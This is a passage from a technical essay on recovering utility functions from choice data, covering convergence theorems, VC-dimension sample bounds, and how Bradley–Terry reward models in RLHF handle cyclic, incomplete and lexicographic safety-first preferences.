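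An upper semicontinuous function may be the best possible even for two purchases. Suppose the shopper again buys 5 kilos of rice and 10 litres of milk for 20 euros in the first week. In the second week, rice costs 4 euros and milk 1 euro, and the shopper buys 6 kilos and 8 litres for 32 euros. At the first week's prices, the second bundle would also have cost 20 euros. At the second week's prices, the first bundle would have cost 30 euros. These choices violate GARP but not the weaker axiom, because only one of the revealed preferences is strict.

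A utility function that fits in the weaker sense must rank the second bundle above the first. But slightly smaller bundles than the second, which would have cost just under 20 euros in the first week, must rank below the first. Utility therefore jumps up at the second bundle, which upper semicontinuity allows but continuity does not. Two purchases can rule out continuity because each implies infinitely many comparisons. A drawback of the weaker sense of fit is that the function ranks the second bundle above the first even though the shopper could have afforded the second in the first week and did not buy it.

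### Why the fitted utility is not unique

The same data can fit utility functions that rank bundles differently, not only rescaled versions of one function. Both the product ab and the function constructed above by Afriat's method fit the purchases of 5 kilos and 10 litres, then 6 kilos and 6 litres. The product ranks 4 kilos and 4 litres above 10 kilos and 1 litre, with values of 16 and 10. The constructed function ranks them in the reverse order, with values of −5 and 0.

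Observing more purchases does not always show how a person ranks two options. In an example from De Pascale and Pegon, the options lie on a line and utility falls on both sides of a best point. Suppose the options are room temperatures and the best is 20 degrees. Choices at positive or negative prices per degree can show that moving further from 20 degrees on either side is worse, but not how 19 degrees compares with 21. One utility function may rank them equally and another may rank 19 above 21, and both fit every observation that can be added without creating a cycle. A direct choice between 19 and 21 degrees would distinguish the two functions.

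### When fitted preferences converge

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study direct choices between pairs of options. Their learner considers a class of possible preferences and, after each experiment, picks any member that fits all the choices so far. A choice of x over y shows only that x is at least as good as y. They prove that the fitted preferences converge to a unique limit under the following assumptions:

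- The space of options is separable, locally compact and completely metrizable, as the plane and the unit square are.
- Every preference in the class is complete, continuous and locally strict. Locally strict means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the first is strictly better.
- The class is closed, so that it contains every limit of preferences in it.
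- The experiments eventually compare every pair from a dense set of options.

Convergence here means closed convergence. If x is at least as good as y in the limit, then there are options xₙ and yₙ that approach x and y, with xₙ at least as good as yₙ in the nth fitted preference. Conversely, if xₙ and yₙ approach x and y, and xₙ is at least as good as yₙ in the nth fitted preference for infinitely many n, then x is at least as good as y in the limit. Small errors in the options therefore do not matter, but a strict preference can become a tie in the limit.

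Local strictness rules out regions of indifference. Without it, total indifference would fit every choice. The class must also be closed, because locally strict preferences can converge to one that is not locally strict. For example, suppose someone prefers larger numbers from 0 to 1, and the experiments never offer 0. A utility function that falls from 1 at 0 to 0 at 1/k and then rises to 1 at 1 fits any finite set of these choices if k is large enough. As k grows, the limiting preference wrongly ranks 0 at least as high as every other number. Chambers and colleagues show that, in general, one can choose locally strict preferences that fit the data but converge to total indifference.

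If the class contains the person's true preference, the limit is that preference. If it doesn't, the learner can converge to a wrong preference, as happens with the lexicographic person. Suppose the learner considers all rankings of the unit square by αx + (1 − α)y, with α from 0 to 1, and uses grids with n = 10, 100, 1000 and so on. All the assumptions hold, and at every stage some ranking in the class fits the choices. Whichever fitting rankings the learner picks, they converge to the ranking by x alone. This limit also fits every choice, because someone who is indifferent between pairs with the same x could always pick the one with the larger y. So the learner cannot tell from the convergence or the fit that the true ranking is outside the class.

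Chambers and colleagues regard continuity as necessary because no finite amount of data allows meaningful inferences without it. They can relax transitivity. For bundles with positive quantities, they need only assume that more of every good is better and that x ≽ y ≻ z ≽ w implies x ≽ w. Continuous preferences that meet these conditions form a closed class, but the class may not be closed if full transitivity is also required.

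### Mistakes and sample sizes

People also make mistakes, so in the statistical version of the model, the experimenter draws the options at random and the person picks the better one with probability above one half. The estimate is the preference in the class that disagrees with the fewest observed choices. It converges in probability to the true preference if the class contains that preference and satisfies the earlier assumptions, and if the random draws cover the whole space and almost never produce ties.

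The number of choices needed depends on how flexible the class of preferences is. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, measure this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. The VC dimension is infinite for complete and transitive preferences on the real line, because if any number of questions each compare two numbers, and no number is used twice, every pattern of answers fits some ranking.

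A class with finite VC dimension is "probably approximately correct" learnable, which means that with enough random choices, the learner can, with high probability, predict most new choices from the same source. Basu and Echenique compare three theories of choice between uncertain payments, assuming that people are neutral towards risk.

| Theory | How it treats beliefs | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
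| Expected utility | one probability distribution | grows linearly with the number of states |
| Choquet expected utility | weights on events that need not add up like probabilities | grows exponentially with the number of states |
| Max–min expected utility | the worst of several probability distributions | infinite with three or more states |

With 10 possible states of the world, 11 choices are enough to make expected utility falsifiable, but Choquet expected utility needs more than 250. With 20 states, Choquet expected utility needs more than 180,000.

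Single-peaked preferences on a line have an infinite VC dimension, although Basu and Echenique also give them as an example with a finite one. Suppose someone's ideal temperature is 20 degrees, and the questions compare 19 with 21, 18 with 22, 17 with 23 and so on. Any pattern of answers is possible, because either temperature in each pair can have slightly higher utility than the other while utility still falls on both sides of 20.

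For classes with a finite VC dimension, Chambers and colleagues bound the number of choices needed to get within distance η of the true preference with probability at least 1 − δ. It grows at most in proportion to

ln(1/δ) / r(η)².

Here r(η) measures how easily random choices separate the true preference from others. It is the smallest difference between the true preference's probability of agreeing with a random choice and that of any preference at least η away. Reducing the permitted chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the bound on the number of choices, but reducing η can increase it much more. For expected utility over lotteries with d prizes, if the probability of a correct choice stays above a fixed number greater than one half, the bound grows like η to the power −8(d − 1). With three prizes, halving η multiplies it by 65,536. This is an upper bound, so the learner may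 need far fewer choices.

If the VC dimension is infinite, estimates can still converge, but the theorem gives no sample size that works for every preference in the class.

### From preferences to utility functions

Recovering a preference does not necessarily recover a utility function. If u represents a preference, so do u/2, u/3, u/4 and so on, but these functions converge to 0, which represents total indifference. So even a learner who knew the preference exactly from the start could choose a sequence of utility functions whose limit does not represent it.

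Andreu Mas-Colell proved that the learner can avoid this for continuous preferences on a separable, locally compact and completely metrizable space. One can assign each preference a utility function so that when the preferences converge, the functions converge too, uniformly on every compact set. But Mas-Colell doubted that there is a simple way to find these functions, and they need not have the form an economist wants, such as an expected utility with separate beliefs and values.

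In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that this problem can remain even if a theory makes its utility representation unique. They solve it for choices between money payments that depend on an uncertain state of the world, assuming that an option that pays more in every state is better. In this setting, if the estimated preferences converge to the true preference, the utilities in many standard theories also converge. Under expected utility, for example, the learner recovers both the person's beliefs about the states and the utility of each amount of money.

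## Learning a utility function from people whose preferences have none

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that gives every answer a numerical reward, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The reward model is in effect an estimated utility function. Whether there is a utility function to estimate depends on what the annotators rank and on whether their preferences are complete and transitive.

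### Rankings of texts

There are countably many finite texts. An alphabet has finitely many symbols, so we can list all texts of length one, then all texts of length two, and so on. Prompt-answer pairs are countable for the same reason, and so are digital images, since a computer stores each one as a finite string of bits.

Every complete and transitive ranking of texts therefore has a utility function. This includes lexicographic rankings, such as when an annotator prefers the text with fewer factual errors and considers style only to break ties. If there is no utility function for a reward model for texts to learn, the ranking must be incomplete or intransitive.

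The model may still be unable to match the target exactly. A reward model that outputs a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible rewards, so it gives many texts the same reward even if the annotator ranks them all differently.

### Lotteries and the continuity axiom

A system that acts under uncertainty chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are success, no change and catastrophe. A lottery is then a pair (c, s), where c is the probability of catastrophe, s is the probability of success, and 1 − c − s is the probability of no change. These pairs fill a triangle in the plane, so there are uncountably many.

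Suppose a person prefers lotteries with a lower chance of catastrophe and, among lotteries that tie, prefers those with a higher chance of success. This ranking is lexicographic, so no real-valued utility function represents it. It is also not upper semicontinuous, because any reduction in the chance of catastrophe, however small, outweighs any loss in the chance of success.

The safety-first person violates one of the four axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better. Continuity means that whenever p ≽ q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. A ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when it has a utility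 function that gives each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

For the safety-first person, let p be certain success, q no change and r catastrophe. Any mixture of p and r that gives r some probability is worse than q, and p alone is better than q. No mixture is exactly as good as q, so continuity fails.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives this lexicographic ranking from an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a positive chance of catastrophe is worse than every lottery with none. Suppose lottery A has a 10% chance of catastrophe and B has a 20% chance. By independence, removing a 10% chance of catastrophe from both doesn't change which is better. A then has no chance of catastrophe and B has a 1/9 chance, so A is better by Safety First, whatever their chances of success.

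Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom concerns only mixtures, but when their other three axioms hold, it determines whether any utility function exists. As Shakerinava and colleagues recount, Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a ranking that satisfies those three can be represented by vectors of expected utilities, compared lexicographically. With finitely many outcomes, the vectors of all lotteries form a convex set. If they lie on one line, position along the line is an ordinary expected utility, and continuity holds. Otherwise, uncountably many values of the first component that varies are each shared by several vectors that the person does not rank equally. A real-valued utility function would need a separate interval for each of these values, and there cannot be uncountably many disjoint intervals of real numbers, so no such function exists.

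People can describe only countably many lotteries in words and figures, and any ranking of those has a utility function. But the safety-first person's ranking cannot be represented by an expected utility. Suppose no change has utility 0, success has utility 1 and catastrophe has utility −K. Someone who maximises expected utility will choose a gamble between success and catastrophe over no change whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 1/(K + 1). If K is a million, they will accept a risk of one in two million. A larger K lowers this limit, but it stays above zero, while the safety-first person refuses every such gamble.

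A person who keeps the risk of catastrophe within a limit, instead of always minimising it, can have a utility function. Suppose they rank every lottery whose chance of catastrophe, c, is more than 1% equally last, and rank the others by their chance of success, s. For any given lottery, the set of lotteries at least as good is closed, so the ranking is upper semicontinuous and Rader's theorem applies. One utility function equals s when c is at most 1% and −1 otherwise.

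No expected utility function represents this ranking, because it violates independence. In this ranking, the status quo is better than a gamble with a 98% chance of success and a 2% chance of catastrophe. If we mix each option in equal parts with the status quo, the status quo stays the same, but the gamble's chance of catastrophe falls to 1% and its chance of success to 49%, which makes it the better option. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate independence, and another to show that they can violate continuity.

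### Rewards for sequences of actions

Reinforcement learning usually assumes not only expected utility but also that the utility of a sequence of events is a sum of rewards, one for each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of such rewards can describe all goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference over lotteries of finite histories can be represented by such rewards exactly when it satisfies the four axioms above and a fifth. The fifth requires that adding the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event. The reward is then Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest observation and action.

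The factor discounts later rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, had already shown that a plain sum of rewards may not be enough, and that an additional additivity axiom makes such a factor unnecessary.

Some simple tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. In a smaller example, an agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and should use each action once. If a Markov reward makes both ways of doing this optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so using the same action twice is optimal too. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and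 three actions, and in nearly every setting some of these sets had no suitable reward.

These failures can occur even when a utility function exists. With finitely many observations and actions, there are only countably many finite histories, so any complete and transitive ranking of them has a utility function. In the two-state example, letting the state record the first action solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on whether the second action differs from the first. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and colleagues showed in 2022 how to construct richer states for such cases. Adding memory to the state would not help the safety-first person, because no real-valued utility function represents that person's ranking of lotteries.

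### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models for language models usually follow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers x and y have rewards r(x) and r(y), then

the probability that x beats y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward. It gives a probability of 1/2 for equal rewards, 2/3 for a difference of 0.693 and 0.73 for a difference of 1. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, and developers choose the rewards that minimise the average loss.

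The formula requires more than transitivity. If x beats y in 2/3 of comparisons and y beats z in 2/3, the odds are 2 to 1 in both cases. The formula multiplies these odds, which implies that x beats z with odds of 4 to 1, or in 80% of comparisons. If the true figure is 60% or 95%, the majorities are still transitive, but no rewards fit the percentages exactly.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the weaker requirement that whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher reward. They prove that, for finitely many answers without ties, such rewards exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Each answer's reward can then be the number of answers it beats by majority.

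Even then, the best Bradley–Terry fit can reverse a majority. Suppose a beats b in 51% of comparisons, a beats c in 51%, and b beats c in 99%. By majority, a ranks first, b second and c last. If the annotators compare every pair equally often, the best fit ranks answers by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.48 for b, 1.02 for a and 0.5 for c. The fitted rewards are about 1.47 for b, 0.78 for a and 0 for c, which imply that b beats a in 67% of comparisons instead of the actual 49%.

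### A cycle of three answers

Liu and colleagues illustrate a Condorcet cycle with three groups of equal size. From best to worst, one group ranks the answers 1, 2, 3, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the last ranks them 3, 1, 2. Answer 1 beats answer 2 in 2/3 of comparisons, and answer 2 beats answer 3 and answer 3 beats answer 1 equally often. Because these majority preferences form a cycle, no utility function can represent them, even though one can represent each person's ranking.

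The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers equal rewards. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences in reward between each answer and the one it usually beats. They add up to 0, because they go once round the cycle. The average loss is

(1/3) × the sum over i of [ln(1 + e^(−dᵢ)) + dᵢ/3],

and the terms dᵢ/3 cancel. The function ln(1 + e^(−d)) is convex, so for differences that add up to 0 the sum is smallest when all three are 0. The model then predicts 1/2 for every comparison, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted 2/3 for each pair would have a loss of 0.637.

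Rewards that rank the answers 1, 2, 3 would have a higher loss than equal rewards but predict the annotator's choice more often. They agree with the majority in two of the three pairs, so they are right in 5/9 of comparisons. Equal rewards are right in 1/2, and a model of the pairs themselves is right in 2/3.

### Perfectly consistent comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model also has a problem when the comparisons fit a utility function perfectly. If x always beats y, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is x's reward minus y's. The loss falls from 0.313 at d = 1 to 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10, but it never reaches 0. Increasing d therefore always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no maximum.

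Developers can keep the difference finite by stopping training early or by adding a penalty for large rewards. With a penalty, the difference depends on how large the penalty is. The best d is about 2.8 if we add 0.01d² to the loss, and about 4.7 if we add 0.001d².

Either number would do for an ordinal utility function, but the developers train the language model to maximise expected reward, so the sizes of the differences matter. The standard objective is expected reward minus τ times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its original version. Maximising this objective multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^(d/τ), where d is the difference between their rewards. With τ = 1 and equal original odds, the language model would favour x by about 17 to 1 for the stronger penalty and by more than 100 to 1 for the weaker one, although the data are the same.

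This can also determine how much risk a system takes. Suppose annotators prefer success to no change in 2/3 of comparisons, always prefer no change to catastrophe, and never compare success with catastrophe. With the stronger penalty on both differences, the reward for success is about 0.64 above the reward for no change, and the reward for catastrophe is about 2.8 below it. A system that maximises expected reward will then choose a gamble between success and catastrophe over no change whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 18%. With the weaker penalty, the limit is 13%. Both limits come from the penalty, as the annotators never said how much risk they would accept. To learn the limit, the developers would have to ask them about gambles.

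### Evidence on cycles and unranked pairs

A few cycles in choice data do not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. Someone who compares three answers in pairs by tossing a coin produces a cycle 25% of the time, because 2 of the 8 equally likely patterns are cycles. Someone with a strict ranking who makes a mistake in 10% of comparisons produces one 9% of the time. To distinguish cyclic preferences from mistakes, researchers need to repeat the same comparisons with the same person.

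Individual people can nevertheless have cyclic preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Suppose an annotator judges three answers on how informative, supportive and practical they are, and prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of the three criteria. If the order from best to worst is 1, 2, 3 on the first criterion, 2, 3, 1 on the second and 3, 1, 2 on the third, the annotator prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which is the same cycle as the three groups.

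Liu and colleagues simulated groups, rather than using data from annotators, by randomly choosing the proportion of people who held each of the six possible rankings of three answers. The group's preferences formed a cycle in about 6% of the draws. They also prove that if at least three people draw their rankings independently from certain random models, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of answers grows.

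That result is weaker evidence about human preferences than it may seem. In the more general of these models, each answer i has a positive weight λᵢ, and a random person ranks i above j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward ln λᵢ, so the population as a whole has a reward function. The cycles come from taking majorities among a fixed number of people. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of cycles in real data.

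There is better evidence that many annotators lack stable preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human judgments, PRISM and PluriHarms. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These figures show how much the results depend on inconsistent annotators. They don't show how often annotators have cyclic preferences, or establish that the filtered results are closer to what people want.

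Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes of inconsistency. Some people have no opinion and answer anyway, some form one on the spot, and some interpret the question differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean informative, supportive or practical. They also cite older experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating. A reward model trained on such a person's choices and one trained on their ratings would be trained to rank A and B in opposite orders.

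Unranked pairs are hard to detect because annotators usually have to choose. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to surveys dramatically changes the distribution of responses. If annotators choose at random between answers they cannot compare, a Bradley–Terry model gives the answers equal rewards, as it would for a tie. Slightly improving one answer can help distinguish the two cases, because the improvement breaks a tie but may leave answers that a person cannot compare unranked.

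Evidence for strictly lexicographic choice is even harder to obtain, because a utility function with a large enough finite weight on the first attribute can fit any finite set of such choices. Everyday behaviour also counts against lexicographic preferences. People who drive to a concert, for example, accept a small risk of death for an evening's entertainment. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

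### Modelling pairs directly

If the preferences form a cycle, developers can replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that one beats the other. This model can represent any pattern of pairwise choices, including the 2/3 cycle, but a cycle has no best answer to train towards.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, looks for an equilibrium of a game instead of a best answer. In the game, each of two language models gives an answer, and the one whose answer is preferred wins. In the cycle of three answers, any single answer loses to some other answer in 2/3 of comparisons. But if a model chooses each answer with probability 1/3, any answer wins against it (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of the time, so none has an advantage.

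Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other by a majority. They give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them in 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons. Nash learning selects the fourth, and so would the best Bradley–Terry fit if every pair were compared equally often. A cycle among lower-ranked answers therefore need not affect which answer is chosen as best. In the example with win rates of 51%, 51% and 99%, there is no cycle, but Nash learning selects *a* while the Bradley–Terry reward favours *b*.

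Liu and colleagues see the mixed equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences. It does this only when no answer beats all the others. If one answer wins every comparison by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium always selects it. When the equilibrium is mixed, people who ask the same question get different answers at random. In the 2/3 cycle, whichever answer is given, a majority would have preferred another.

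Comparing pairs also takes a lot of computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the computation needed to rank answers with early pairwise models grows with the square of the number of answers. For 100 answers, a reward model computes 100 scores, while a full comparison covers 4,950 pairs. The paper instead separates preferences explicitly into transitive and cyclic parts.

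### Rewards with several components

A vector of rewards can represent the safety-first person's preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues give catastrophe the vector (−1, 0) and each safe outcome the vector (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. The first component of a lottery's expected value is then minus the chance of catastrophe, and the second component ranks lotteries that have the same chance of catastrophe. The two components have to remain separate. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* notes that many systems with several rewards eventually combine them into one score, which brings back the limits of a single reward.

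Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, had already proved that no single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as a lexicographic goal with two rewards, unless one of those two rewards is trivial or they rank all policies in the same or exactly opposite order. A single reward can still make any particular deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate consider this insufficient because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly.

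Shakerinava and colleagues extended the theory to sequences of events in 2025. They proved that under a discounting condition, a finite environment with lexicographic rewards has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards, whereas goals with constraints may require random actions. They also compared methods on a path-planning problem in which the shortest route crosses an unsafe region. Penalizing risk, or setting a constraint that permits some risk, produces a path through part of that region, while the lexicographic method produces a path around it.

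A system only has estimates of risk, and these will almost never be exactly equal. A difference of one in a billion would decide the choice, and the second component would hardly ever matter. Treating similar risks as equal can create a cycle. Suppose three plans have risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2%, and the riskier plans are more likely to succeed. If we ignore differences in risk of up to 1 percentage point, the second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because their risks differ by more than 1 point. Comparing each plan only with the safest one available avoids the cycle, but the choice between two plans can then depend on whether a third is available.

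### Keeping a set of utility functions

When preferences are incomplete, a learner can keep every utility function that fits them and treat one answer as better than another only when all of these functions rank it higher. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes the set of these functions as a cone, meaning that it contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. When there are finitely many options, finitely many linear inequalities define the cone, so standard linear programming methods apply.

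This preserves unranked pairs but not cycles. If a is better than b, b better than c and c better than a, any function that never gives a better option a lower value must give all three the same value, as the Bradley–Terry model does. For lexicographic preferences, Aryal finds that only one of the functions is continuous, up to a positive multiple.

A set of functions also doesn't determine what to do when they rank options differently. A system could ask a person, keep to a default action, or choose the option whose lowest value across the functions is highest. The last rule requires the functions to have comparable scales, which the rankings alone do not provide.

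*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. For example, suppose half of one group ranks three answers 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1, while in a second group all six rankings are equally common. Pooled comparisons would split evenly on every pair in both groups. Full rankings would distinguish the groups, because nobody in the first ranks answer 2 first, while a third of the second does.

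### A single reward as an approximation

Many developers accept that a single reward does not represent human preferences exactly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to noisy and partly intransitive preferences. It corrects labels, or gives them less weight, when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. In an analysis of human agreement, its combination of people, language models and retrieval reached 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone.

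These figures support the method as a way to remove mistakes, but they do not show that the removed cycles were mistakes. A reward model that gives each answer one number cannot represent a cyclic preference, even if the annotators really hold it.

Another defence from Bowling and colleagues is that the irrational behaviour psychologists observe does not rule out rational goals, because expressing a goal is different from acting on it. This is reasonable when a designer can state a goal directly, but it helps less in RLHF, where the learner has only people's choices and must decide which to treat as mistakes.

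For texts with clear differences in quality, the approximation may do little harm. Ghafouri and colleagues think stable preferences plausibly support many such judgments. The approximation is riskier for rare catastrophes, even if a developer sets a large penalty for them. If success has utility 1 and catastrophe −1,000,000, a system will accept an extra one-in-ten-million risk of catastrophe for any increase of more than 10 percentage points in the chance of success. Someone might agree to this once, but over ten million such choices with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.
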